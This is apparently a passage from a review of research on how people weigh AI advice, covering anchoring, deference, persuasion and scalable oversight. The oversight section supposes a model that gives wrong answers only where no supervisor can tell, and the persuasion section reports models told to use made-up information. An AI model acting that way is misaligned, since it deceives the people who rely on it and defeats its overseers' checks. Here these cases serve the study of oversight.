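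People who trusted the AI more said they used the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more (0.26). Participants rated their trust after finishing the task, so the study can't show that trust stops people from checking. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so people who read the documents carefully would have found more errors and might have trusted the AI less as a result. The link is also weak, since trust accounts for about 8% of the variation in reported use of the evidence.

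The trust results are also inconsistent. Overall, people who trusted the AI more followed it more often (a correlation of 0.43), but the paper reports a negative correlation in each of the three explanation groups. Since the groups hardly differed in trust, the overall and group results can't both be right, and the paper may have a sign error.

People can read the evidence and still judge it badly. In a study by Warren and colleagues that removed the source names, some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. An AI that gives many precise figures could therefore seem well supported even if they are wrong.

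### Opinions, which have no answer key

Unlike a factual claim about masks, an opinion on whether a government should raise taxes can't be scored as correct or incorrect. Researchers who study opinions therefore need a substitute measure, such as the accuracy of what the AI said.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this substitute in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most then talked to one of 19 AI models that was trying to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. An AI model with web search then scored the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. On a sample of claims, its scores correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

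Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but the methods that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The researchers tried eight styles of argument, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The most persuasive style, concentrating on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be persuasive. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate in this style and 78% in the others.

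The researchers also changed the models themselves. The table shows the effects in percentage points:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | +0.3 | +4.9 |
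| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7 | −2.5 |

Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to persuade people, because in the last two rows accuracy changed but the effects on persuasion could be due to chance. The number of claims mattered more. Each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more movement, and the number of inaccurate claims made no clear difference once the researchers took the total into account. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to concentrate on facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. A model that has to produce that many claims may run out of good ones.

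People in these conversations seem to have responded more to the amount of evidence than to its quality. But Hackenburg and colleagues never changed the quality by much while keeping the amount the same. Telling a model to make things up lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too little to show whether people would notice a big difference. A better test would give everyone ten claims and vary how many were true.

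Telling a model to be accurate weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories, but telling a model to make things up didn't strengthen its political arguments. These findings are compatible. Political questions usually have plenty of true facts on both sides, so invented ones add little. Many conspiracy theories have few good facts in their favour, so a model that must stick to the truth has less evidence to use.

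Claim accuracy is a useful but limited substitute for an answer key. A change of opinion about a tax is badly founded if it rests on a false figure, but it can be badly founded even if every figure is true, because the AI may have left out the other side or the figures may have little to do with what the person cares about. Accuracy scores also describe the whole conversation, so they can't show which claims changed the person's mind. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) addresses this by asking people for their beliefs throughout a conversation and labelling each of the AI's messages as an appeal to logic, emotion or character. Combined with fact-checking, this method could show whether people move more after true claims than after false ones. However, asking people repeatedly may make them more attached to their earlier answers.

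### Deliberative polls as a standard

Another substitute for an answer key is how people's opinions change after careful discussion. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the results of four such polls from 2019 to 2023 with the effects of talking to AI. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed policies on a topic from the polls, such as voting rules, energy or how chatbots should behave. The rest talked to the AI about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. Participants gave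 their opinions on the policies before and after the conversation.

Across 65 policy proposals, the average shift after an AI conversation tended to go in the same direction as the average shift in the polls. This link was absent among people who had talked about travel, so it comes from discussing the topic, not merely from answering twice or using a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects.

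In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it didn't shrink after the AI conversations. Participants' opinions overall became slightly more spread out after they talked to the AI, although the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but didn't test this.

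Similar average shifts can hide this difference. Suppose two people rate a proposal 3 and 7 out of 10:

| | First person | Second person | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| After a deliberative poll | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 |
| After talking to an AI | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 5 |

In the poll, both people moved toward each other, while after the AI conversation one became more extreme and the other didn't move. The average rose by half a point both times, so comparing averages wouldn't show this difference.

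For this reason, the benchmark can give some indication of a model's overall influence but very little of whether any one person followed the evidence. Unlike fact-checking, it takes account of what an AI leaves out, because people in a deliberative poll hear the opposing arguments. But Hewitt and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose the briefing materials, that polls go out of date, and that an AI could sometimes inform people better than a poll would. In that last case, the benchmark would penalise the AI for a departure from the poll that should count in its favour.

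Deliberative polls also can't fully separate the effect of evidence from the influence of other people. Participants learn new facts, but they also spend hours with experts and with other people who may be more confident than they are. Some may change their minds because of who made an argument, and the before-and-after surveys would count that as a result of deliberation.

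## Separating anchoring from learning

A number can change someone's estimate even when it has no bearing on the answer. Englich and colleagues showed this in 2006 with experienced legal professionals, who in one experiment tossed two dice before deciding on a sentence. According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), the professionals shifted their sentences toward random numbers.

Psychologists call this pull anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1974, proposing that people start from the number in front of them and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) counts anchoring among the most widely replicated findings about human decisions. To measure the pull, researchers can give two groups different numbers and divide the gap between the groups' typical answers by the gap between the numbers. If people who see 20 typically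 estimate 35, and people who see 80 typically estimate 50, the pull is 15/60, or 0.25.

An AI's estimate is usually some evidence about the correct answer, so some movement toward it is justified. Anchoring is any movement beyond that. The weight of advice measures the total movement, so a weight of 0.6 is too high if the AI's estimate justifies 0.5 and too low if it justifies 0.75.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

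Rosbach and colleagues tested for anchoring by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI, an image-detection program built on FCOS, a 2019 design, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, the experts had only 10 seconds per image for half of the images.

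One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert switched from one side of 25% to the side the AI's estimate was on. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The researchers report those 38 cases, 7% of the 560, as automation bias.

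Like the counts of over-reliance described earlier, the 7% doesn't measure how often experts gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include many where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Some of the 38 crossings would have happened without the AI. The experts' estimates were off by about 14 points on average, so someone who said 22% in the first round could easily say 28% two weeks later.

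The experts gave the AI's advice a mean weight of 0.51 on the normalised formula. In a regression, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own had a weight of 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues interpret these figures as a moderate anchoring effect.

But a weight of about half is also what good judgment would produce. Suppose the expert's squared errors average P and the AI's average A, and the two err independently. An expert who gives the AI a weight of w will have an average squared error of

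(1 − w)² × P + w² × A

which is smallest when w = P / (P + A). If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is one half, and it cuts the squared error in half. Rosbach and colleagues themselves cite 50% as the rational use of independent advice, but then point out that their experts exceeded the 30% or so that people usually give. That is a comparison with people who use advice too little. In this study the AI was closer to the truth than the expert 297 times and further from it 234 times, so a weight near half was reasonable.

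Because of the two-week gap, an expert who ignores the AI can also appear to have been influenced by it. Suppose the expert never looks at the AI's estimate and judges every image afresh. If the old estimate and the AI's are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the new estimate will be closer to the AI's about as often as it is closer to the old one, and the normalised weight will average 0.5. Regression has the same problem. If the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points and the errors in each estimate have a standard deviation of 15, the regression gives the ignored AI a weight of about 0.42.

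Real experts repeat some of their own mistakes, which would lower both figures, but nobody can tell by how much without a group that made both estimates without AI. The AI probably had some influence, since the experts' average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Practice may also have helped, because the AI always came in the second round.

Rosbach and colleagues also split the cases by the quality of the advice. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's, and 0.30 when it was further away. They take the 0.30 as a sign that experts couldn't fully disregard poor advice. A more generous reader might see the gap between the two figures as a sign that experts could tell good advice from bad. A fresh look at the image could produce the same gap, though. Suppose the true figure is 40% and the expert's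 second estimate is 42%, made without looking at the AI:

| Expert's old estimate | AI's estimate | Apparent weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 0.86 |
| 42 | 60 | 0 |

The second estimate is close to the truth, so it is also close to the first estimate or the AI's answer if either was accurate.

The result on time pressure has a similar weakness. The regression weight on the AI was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as stronger anchoring. But the countdown also raised the experts' average error without the AI from 13.6 to 15.3 points, a roughly 27% increase in squared error. If the experts and the AI had been equally accurate before, the best weight on the AI would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. Experts should rely more on the AI when time pressure worsens their own estimates but not the AI's, and the observed increase of 0.07 is about the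 right size.

The researchers also found that experts who gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one ended up further from the truth when hurried, by 27.8 points on average against 19.4 without the countdown. Each condition had only 19 such cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Taking the information out of the advice

A cleaner test makes the number worthless and tells people so. Suppose everyone in the hydropower example starts at 40, and the researchers randomly assign what they see next:

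| What people see | Average final judgment |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but they answer again | 43 |
| "60", described as a random number | 46 |
| "60", described as an AI's estimate | 52 |

Three points of the 12-point movement come from thinking again, three from anchoring, and six from treating the number as information. Whether those six points are too many depends on how accurate the AI is. The calculation assumes that a number anchors people equally whether they are told it is random or the AI's answer, but people may find a random number easier to ignore.

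The label on the advice matters because if people move toward random advice believing it comes from a good tool, they are mistaken about the tool, which isn't the same as being anchored.

Researchers can also withdraw the advice after people have seen it. The participant reads the AI's estimate, learns that it belongs to a different case, and then answers. Any remaining movement toward the number can't be learning. Fysh and Bindemann came close to this in a 2018 experiment that asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person and to ignore the judgments an AI had supplied. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that people used the judgments anyway. But being told to ignore advice doesn't make it wrong, so a participant who wanted to do well might have kept using a tool that seemed reliable.

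Withdrawing advice separates anchoring from learning best when the advice is only a number. If a chatbot also mentions a dam the person had never heard of, they can still reasonably use that fact after the researcher withdraws the estimate, so any remaining shift may be partly learning. People may also overcorrect, as they seem to have done in the conspiracy experiments, where belief fell below its starting point after the researchers revealed that the AI had misled them. If some people overcorrect and others remain anchored, the average could suggest no anchoring.

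The veterinary X-ray study by Fogliato and colleagues used another method. It changed how the screen presented the advice while keeping the evidence almost the same. For each of the 33 possible findings, the radiologists could see the AI's confidence as a percentage, along with a red triangle if the confidence was 60% or higher. A confidence of 59% is practically the same evidence as 60%, so people responding only to the evidence should have treated the two almost identically.

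Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked a finding as present 20% of the time when the AI's confidence was between 55% and 59%, and 48% of the time when it was between 60% and 65%. Among those who made a provisional diagnosis first, the figures were 25% and 40%. After allowing for radiologists' general tendency to mark more findings as the AI's confidence rose, the researchers estimated that the triangle added 24 percentage points in the first group and 11 in the second.

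The triangle clearly had an effect of its own, but the effect may not have been anchoring. Radiologists had 33 findings to check on every X-ray, so a red mark could prompt them to look at something they would otherwise have skipped. The effect was also smaller for critical findings. When the AI flagged a finding that wasn't critical, radiologists who had the AI from the start agreed with it 76% of the time, against 65% for those who judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

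### Advice before or after a first judgment

Most researchers who study anchoring on AI advice vary when participants see the advice. One group sees it along with the case, and the other makes an initial judgment first. Both groups end up with the same information. Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, so the order should not affect the final judgment. If the groups' final judgments differ, something besides the information has influenced at least one of them.

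In the X-ray study, 11 radiologists saw the AI's output from the start and 8 made their own judgment before seeing it. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), workers recruited online read short descriptions of offenders from Pennsylvania and estimated the chance that each would be rearrested within three years. They saw a statistical tool's estimate either with the description or after giving their first answer.

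In the last of their three experiments, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people judge 120 pairs of photographs. The AI, which used the 2015 face-recognition model FaceNet, was correct on 92.5% of them. Participants judged a third of the pairs alone and a third with the AI's verdict on the screen. For the remaining third, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer.

In Introzzi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, about 40 people in the UK estimated the asking prices of London homes from pictures and descriptions. They received advice from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in both orders. The table shows the results.

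| Task | Who ended up closer to the AI | Result with advice from the start | Result with a first judgment, then advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of dogs | People with advice from the start | 91% correct | 90% correct |
| Rearrest | People who judged first | Nearly the same accuracy in both orders | |
| Matching faces | People who judged first | 92.3% correct | 93.2% correct |
| House prices | No clear difference | Average error £84,800 | Average error £79,000 |

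(The 92.3% follows from the error rates that Kokje and colleagues report.)

The order made no clear difference to accuracy in any of the four experiments. In three of them, it affected how closely people followed the AI, but not always in the direction expected if people were anchoring on the AI.

The face-matching result is easy to misread. Kokje and colleagues say that people followed advice less often when it came after a contradictory answer of their own. That is true of the advice people saw, but people in that condition saw advice only when they disagreed with it. With the verdict on the screen from the start, people who would have agreed anyway also count as following. A fair comparison includes every pair of photographs:

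| Final answer matches the AI's | Verdict from the start | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 94% | 96% |
| When the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |

Judging first brought people closer to the AI's answer both when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers note that many of the matching wrong answers came from people who had made the AI's mistake on their own and so never saw a verdict. Judging first looks better without these cases, but excluding them from only one condition makes the comparison unfair. About as many people in the other condition would presumably have made the same mistake alone, and their cases were kept.

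### Why the experiments disagree

The effort of revising an answer may explain some of the conflict. In the X-ray study, radiologists had to go back through a list of 33 findings to revise a finished diagnosis, and they changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. In the face study, changing an answer took one keypress, and people changed theirs in 44% of disagreements.

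Kokje and colleagues' procedure also invited people to reconsider only when they disagreed with the AI. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who changed their answer, even through a random slip, moved to the AI's. People who agreed with the AI got no second try, so they could not move away from its answer.

In the rearrest study, the median participant spent 10 seconds on each case. People reading that fast may skim past a number shown beside a description, but they can hardly miss one shown on its own after they have answered. Participants substantially revised their probabilities toward the tool's but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions, and many predicted a rearrest even when they had put the chance well below 50%. An experiment that recorded only the yes-or-no predictions would therefore have found little movement.

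Experiments on advice from other people have been just as inconsistent. *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (Joaquin, 2023) compares several. Koehler and Beauregard asked people in which year historical events took place, and those who saw someone else's estimate before making their own ended up closer to it than those who made their own first. Rader and colleagues asked people to guess ages from photographs and found the same for extreme advice, but the reverse for advice in the middle of the usual range.

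Rader and colleagues suggest that the reversal happens because people who see a plausible number begin by asking themselves whether the truth is higher or lower, then move away from the number in that direction. People did this more when they had little confidence in the advice. An AI's estimates are often plausible numbers too, so the same tendency might explain why the workers who saw the rearrest tool's estimate first ended up further from it. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton didn't test that explanation.

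Some AI experiments have found better results from asking people for their own answer first. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, people who recorded a prediction before seeing a risk score made slightly better predictions overall. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered first. Small samples may account for part of the disagreement between studies, especially about wrong advice. In the face study, the AI was wrong on only three of every 40 pairs, so each participant saw few errors.

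### When a person's own answer is the anchor

To tell which group is biased, we need to know how much weight the AI's estimate deserves, as well as the difference between the two orders. Suppose people give the AI a weight of 0.6 when they see its estimate first and 0.4 when they judge first. If the right weight is 0.5, both groups are off by the same amount. If it is 0.4, seeing the AI's estimate first has anchored people on it. If it is 0.6, the people who saw the AI's estimate first weighted it correctly, and the others gave too much weight to their own first answer.

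Joaquin's experiment tested this second possibility. Participants made investment decisions, in which people typically react too little to new information, and the advice came from an accurate algorithm. People who saw the advice first underreacted less than people who judged alone. People who judged first and then saw the same advice did not do significantly better than people with no advice. Joaquin concludes that those who judged first had anchored on their own estimates.

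The same kind of commitment shrank the survey effects described earlier, so a before-and-after experiment itself anchors people to their first answers.

An experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, which Joaquin also describes, compared people who had their own opinion with people who had none. Participants estimated the calories in foods after seeing other people's estimates. Some knew which food it was and gave an estimate before seeing the advice. Others saw only the advice and never learned what the food was, and they were more accurate. Those who knew the food had more information, but they gave their own opinions so much weight that they would have done better without them. The experiment can't separate the effect of stating an estimate from the effect of having an opinion.

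Kokje and colleagues' participants also seem to have been reluctant to change their first answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.2, much better than the 0.43 in Berger and colleagues' pooled data. But participants kept 41% of their wrong answers even though the tool that contradicted them was right more than 90% of the time. They were also less confident when they correctly switched than when they correctly kept their answer.

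Whether to ask people for their own judgment first therefore depends on how accurate the AI is and which order brings people closer to its answer. In the X-ray study, radiologists ended up closer to the AI when they saw it from the start. On findings that experts rarely dispute, radiologists who saw it from the start were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, against 94% for those who judged first. When the AI was wrong, they were right 62% of the time, against 66%. At those rates, showing the AI from the start leads to more correct judgments if the AI is right more than about two thirds of the time. That threshold is very rough because the study had only 19 radiologists.

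In the face study, people ended up closer to the AI's answer when they judged first. They gained about 2 points from judging first when the AI was right and lost about 9 when it was wrong, so judging first would help overall only if the AI was right more than about 85% of the time.

Letting people choose when to see the advice doesn't separate anchoring from learning either. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's verdict, and did so on 27% of the pairs. They followed advice more often when they asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. They made more mistakes when they didn't ask for advice that would have been right, and overall they were no more accurate than with the verdict always on the screen.

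A hospital or border agency that wants to keep people's judgments independent could record a person's first judgment and use a formula to combine it with the AI's answer, without asking for a second judgment. The person then can't be swayed by the AI's answer or discount it. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which combining the judgments of one trained facial examiner and one algorithm in this way gave perfect accuracy. This method prevents anchoring on either answer, but it also stops the person from acting on anything they notice only after seeing the AI's answer.

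## Separating deference from use of the evidence

A person can give an AI's estimate exactly the right weight without knowing why the estimate is right. They may have found the AI's reasons convincing, or they may have relied on it because it is usually accurate. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) illustrates the difference with two cases. If a physicist tells you that there are more than four phases of matter, you believe it without checking because physicists know about such things. If a friend tells you not to buy a certain mountain bike, you may not think much of their opinion on bikes. But you may change your mind when they remind you that you only need a bike for five flat, paved miles to work, because that is a good reason whoever gives it.

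You defer when you believe the physicist, and you use the evidence when you change your mind about the bike. People often do both at once, treating a source's word as one reason among several. Both have the same effect on the final judgment, so no formula that measures how far a judgment moved can separate them.

### When deference is justified

Deference is often sensible, since nobody has time to verify everything. According to Landes and colleagues, it is rational to defer to a competent and trustworthy source unless there is good reason to doubt the source or the claim. It also matters whether the person could have judged the reasons themselves. Suppose two people move from 40% to 60% on the hydropower question because a tool gave that figure. One has no data but knows that the tool has come within a few points on fifty similar questions. The other ignores a list of the country's power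 stations on the same screen, which shows that hydropower supplies 45%. Both have a weight of advice of 1, but only the first person's deference is justified.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, studied a choice that people could in principle check, between two virtual index funds, one clearly better than the other. A chatbot raised the share of participants choosing the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice.

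That disclosure gave people a reason to trust the source less, so anyone relying on it should have moved less. Perhaps they ignored the disclosure, or perhaps the chatbot's arguments persuaded them and its motives seemed irrelevant. Either way, many of them skipped a comparison that would have shown the advice was bad.

How much deference is justified also depends on the quality of the source, and deferring too little to a good adviser is as much a failure as deferring to a bad one. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were better than the participant and some were worse, and they differed in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Advice improved participants' performance, but by less than it could have, partly because participants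 gave their own judgment too much weight whoever was advising them, and so deferred too little to the good advisers.

Landes and colleagues think deferring to a language model is particularly inappropriate because it produces text from statistical patterns without any concern for truth. But a model, like a thermometer, can deserve trust for its accuracy alone. The objection is stronger for moral questions, where there is no answer key for checking a model's accuracy. Landes and colleagues also argue that people who take their moral views from others don't develop their own understanding, which would be a loss even if the views were correct.

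### The same advice under two labels

Researchers measure how much the source matters by giving everyone the same advice and telling some people that it came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Any difference in how far people move toward the advice then comes from the label. In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, people moved further when they thought the estimate came from an algorithm, but several later studies have found little or no difference.

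In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli and three colleagues gave members of the public four kinds of task. Participants stated how strongly they believed in an answer, saw advice labelled "human" or "AI", and stated their belief again. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the data by plotting final judgments against initial ones, separately for each label and for different strengths of advice. They found similar patterns for both labels, which they call suggestive evidence that people may not respond differently to the same advice from a human or an AI.

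The design depends on deceiving people about the source of the advice, because real human advisers would often give different advice from an AI. In Kovach and colleagues' face-age experiment, people's own verdicts matched the AI's in only 62.5% of cases. A researcher could avoid deception by choosing human advisers who agree with the AI, but those advisers would be unusual, and participants who expect typical human advice may misjudge what they are getting.

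If people move equally for both labels, they may have weighed the advice on its merits, or they may have trusted both sources equally and deferred to both. Adding a label with no authority would help separate these explanations. If people move 8 points for "an expert" and 8 for "an AI" but only 3 for "a guess by a stranger", then about 5 of the 8 points depend on the stated source.

People who respond differently to advice labelled as human or AI aren't necessarily prejudiced. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they think them less able from people who dislike choosing them. A belief about ability can be justified, and it should change when people see how the tool performs. Disliking algorithms has no bearing on whether an answer is correct. In Antoniou's experiment, participants evaluated answers to economic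 questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers.

### What people prefer and what they follow

In November 2026, Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, published three investment experiments with more than 1,250 participants. According to a report by the Ukrainian news outlet Ракурс, *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people"), participants first said whether they would rather have advice from a human or an AI. They then made an investment decision with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could revise their decision. Most preferred a human adviser, but human and AI advisers influenced them equally.

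The researchers compare this with learning styles. Someone may prefer watching a video but learn more from a text. Similarly, a dislike of AI may affect which adviser people choose without affecting how they use the advice.

An earlier stage of the research makes the gap look less dramatic. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a 2023 poster by Musso and Kappes, reports two experiments of the same kind, with 138 and 578 participants. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), the average preference in the first was about 57, only slightly on the human side. The average weight of advice was 0.43 and did not differ between the AI and human advisers. However, people with strong preferences gave more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred.

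An average can hide the effect of the source label when some people prefer human advice and others prefer AI advice. Suppose half of a group gives human advice a weight of 0.5 and AI advice a weight of 0.4, and the other half does the reverse. Both kinds of advice then have an average weight of 0.45, although the source affected everyone. Researchers who want to find deference to AI therefore need to measure people's attitudes as well as vary the label.

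In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 participants judged whether 80 faces were real photographs or AI-made images. Each face came with guidance that supposedly came from humans or from an AI and was correct exactly half of the time. Among people who saw "AI" guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from AI-made ones. Among those who saw "human" guidance, trust in humans made no difference to how well they told the faces apart.

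Guidance that is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so following it can only make people less accurate. Suppose someone judges 70% of faces correctly alone but copies the guidance on one face in five. Their accuracy falls to 66%, and their d′ for telling real faces from synthetic ones from about 1.05 to about 0.8. The natural interpretation is that people who liked AI copied the guidance more often.

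The evidence for this is indirect. People saw the guidance together with the face, so they made no initial judgment that could be used to count switches. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, and people who like AI may differ in other ways, such as how well they can spot a synthetic face. The best check would be to test whether positive attitudes to AI also went with poorer judgments among people who saw human guidance. The comparison with trust in humans is less useful because it changes both the attitude being measured and the label on the guidance. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance "may be uniquely placed to engender biases", which is plausible but goes beyond what these comparisons can show.

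Some null results may only mean that people didn't notice the label. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a short nutrition text hardly changed readers' ratings. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled text recalled any mention of a source. If the label had changed ratings by 10 points, but only among people who noticed it, the overall average would have changed by only about 4.

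Experiments with real advisers avoid false labels, but they can't isolate the effect of the source because the advice differs too. In three experiments with 1,176 people, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) compared investment recommendations from ChatGPT with those from a financial professional. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, although most chose the professional when they could pick an adviser. They may have deferred to ChatGPT or found its recommendations more convincing. The paper's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations, which fits the second possibility better.

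People's ratings of an adviser are also a poor measure of deference. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment in which people decided about a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and gave reasons for their recommendations more often. But donation decisions did not differ among the three groups. Apparently, people can trust an adviser without following its advice, at least when deciding what to do with money.

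### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

Deference is least acceptable when a person's job is to check the AI. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. This seemed to show that people could find flaws in a more knowledgeable system's answers by questioning it.

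Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 of them right, for a score of 55. The model gets 75 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person keeps their own 40 answers and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, they get 45 of those right and score 85. They beat both the model and their own unaided score without evaluating any of the model's arguments.

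In the transcripts of 399 attempts at factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended with the wrong one. They did best when they sent none. One would expect this if people answered easy questions alone and the conversations didn't help much with the hard ones. A second set of questions was about long stories that participants didn't have time to read, so they couldn't have known the answers already. On those questions, the number of messages wasn't linked to accuracy.

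But the transcripts can't settle the matter, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes even if people were examining the model's answers with great skill. Recchia and colleagues say only that the rule may explain some of the gains.

The rule is a perfectly good way to answer questions, and the deference in it may be fully justified by the model's record. It is a poor way to supervise a model, because a supervisor has to notice when the model is wrong. The table shows what happens as the model gets better or the questions get harder, again assuming that the model's mistakes are unrelated to what the person knows:

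| Situation | Person alone | Model alone | Person using the rule | Model's mistakes that the person catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows 40 answers | 55 | 75 | 85 | 10 of 25 |
| Same questions, better model | 55 | 95 | 97 | 2 of 5 |
| Harder questions, person knows 4 answers | 28 | 75 | 76 | 1 of 25 |

The person catches mistakes only on questions they could have answered without the model. A better model makes fewer of those mistakes and will probably learn the easy answers first, so the person's contribution may shrink even faster than in the table. People will also want to use better models on problems that no supervisor can solve, where the rule amounts to accepting every answer. A model that deliberately gave wrong answers only where nobody could tell would never be caught.

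A researcher can detect deference by comparing people's scores with the score they would get by copying the model. In many experiments on supervision, the copying score is too easy to beat. In studies such as the debate experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the single adviser is right about half of the time, so copying it does no better than chance. Recchia and colleagues instead used models that were right on 75% of two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, which few participants could have answered alone.

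In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed the questions with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and half of them also saw its arguments for both answers. Those who saw the arguments got 73% right. The others got 69%, less than they would have got by copying the model. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They gave an initial judgment, saw an answer from GPT-4, gave a second judgment, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and then gave a final judgment. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%.

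Participants moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their research helped somewhat, but it was still no more accurate than copying GPT-4's answer. The lists of suggested points may have been part of the problem. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

### Changing or removing the reasons

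Another way to find out whether people use an AI's reasons is to change the reasons and keep the recommendation the same. The table shows how far three imaginary people might move toward the same recommendation:

| How the person decides | No reasons | Good reasons | Absurd reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Goes only by the reasons | 0 points | 10 points | 0 points |
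| Defers unless something seems wrong | 10 points | 10 points | 2 points |

Landes and colleagues ran this comparison with everyday moral dilemmas that set people's own interests against those of others, such as whether to go out of your way to pick up litter in a park. In one study, participants found human advisers more trustworthy, but the same advice persuaded them equally whether it was attributed to a language model or a human philosopher. In another, participants first saw a real model give either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice, and the model's advice on the dilemmas was equally persuasive in both cases.

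Neither result separates deference from use of the evidence, because the label and the model's past performance should make no difference either to people who judge advice purely by its reasons or to people who accept whatever they read. To tell these groups apart, the final study had the model give good reasons, no reasons or patently absurd reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, and absurd reasons seemed to make the recommendation less persuasive. This matches the last row of the table, and Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each response as long as it seems good enough.

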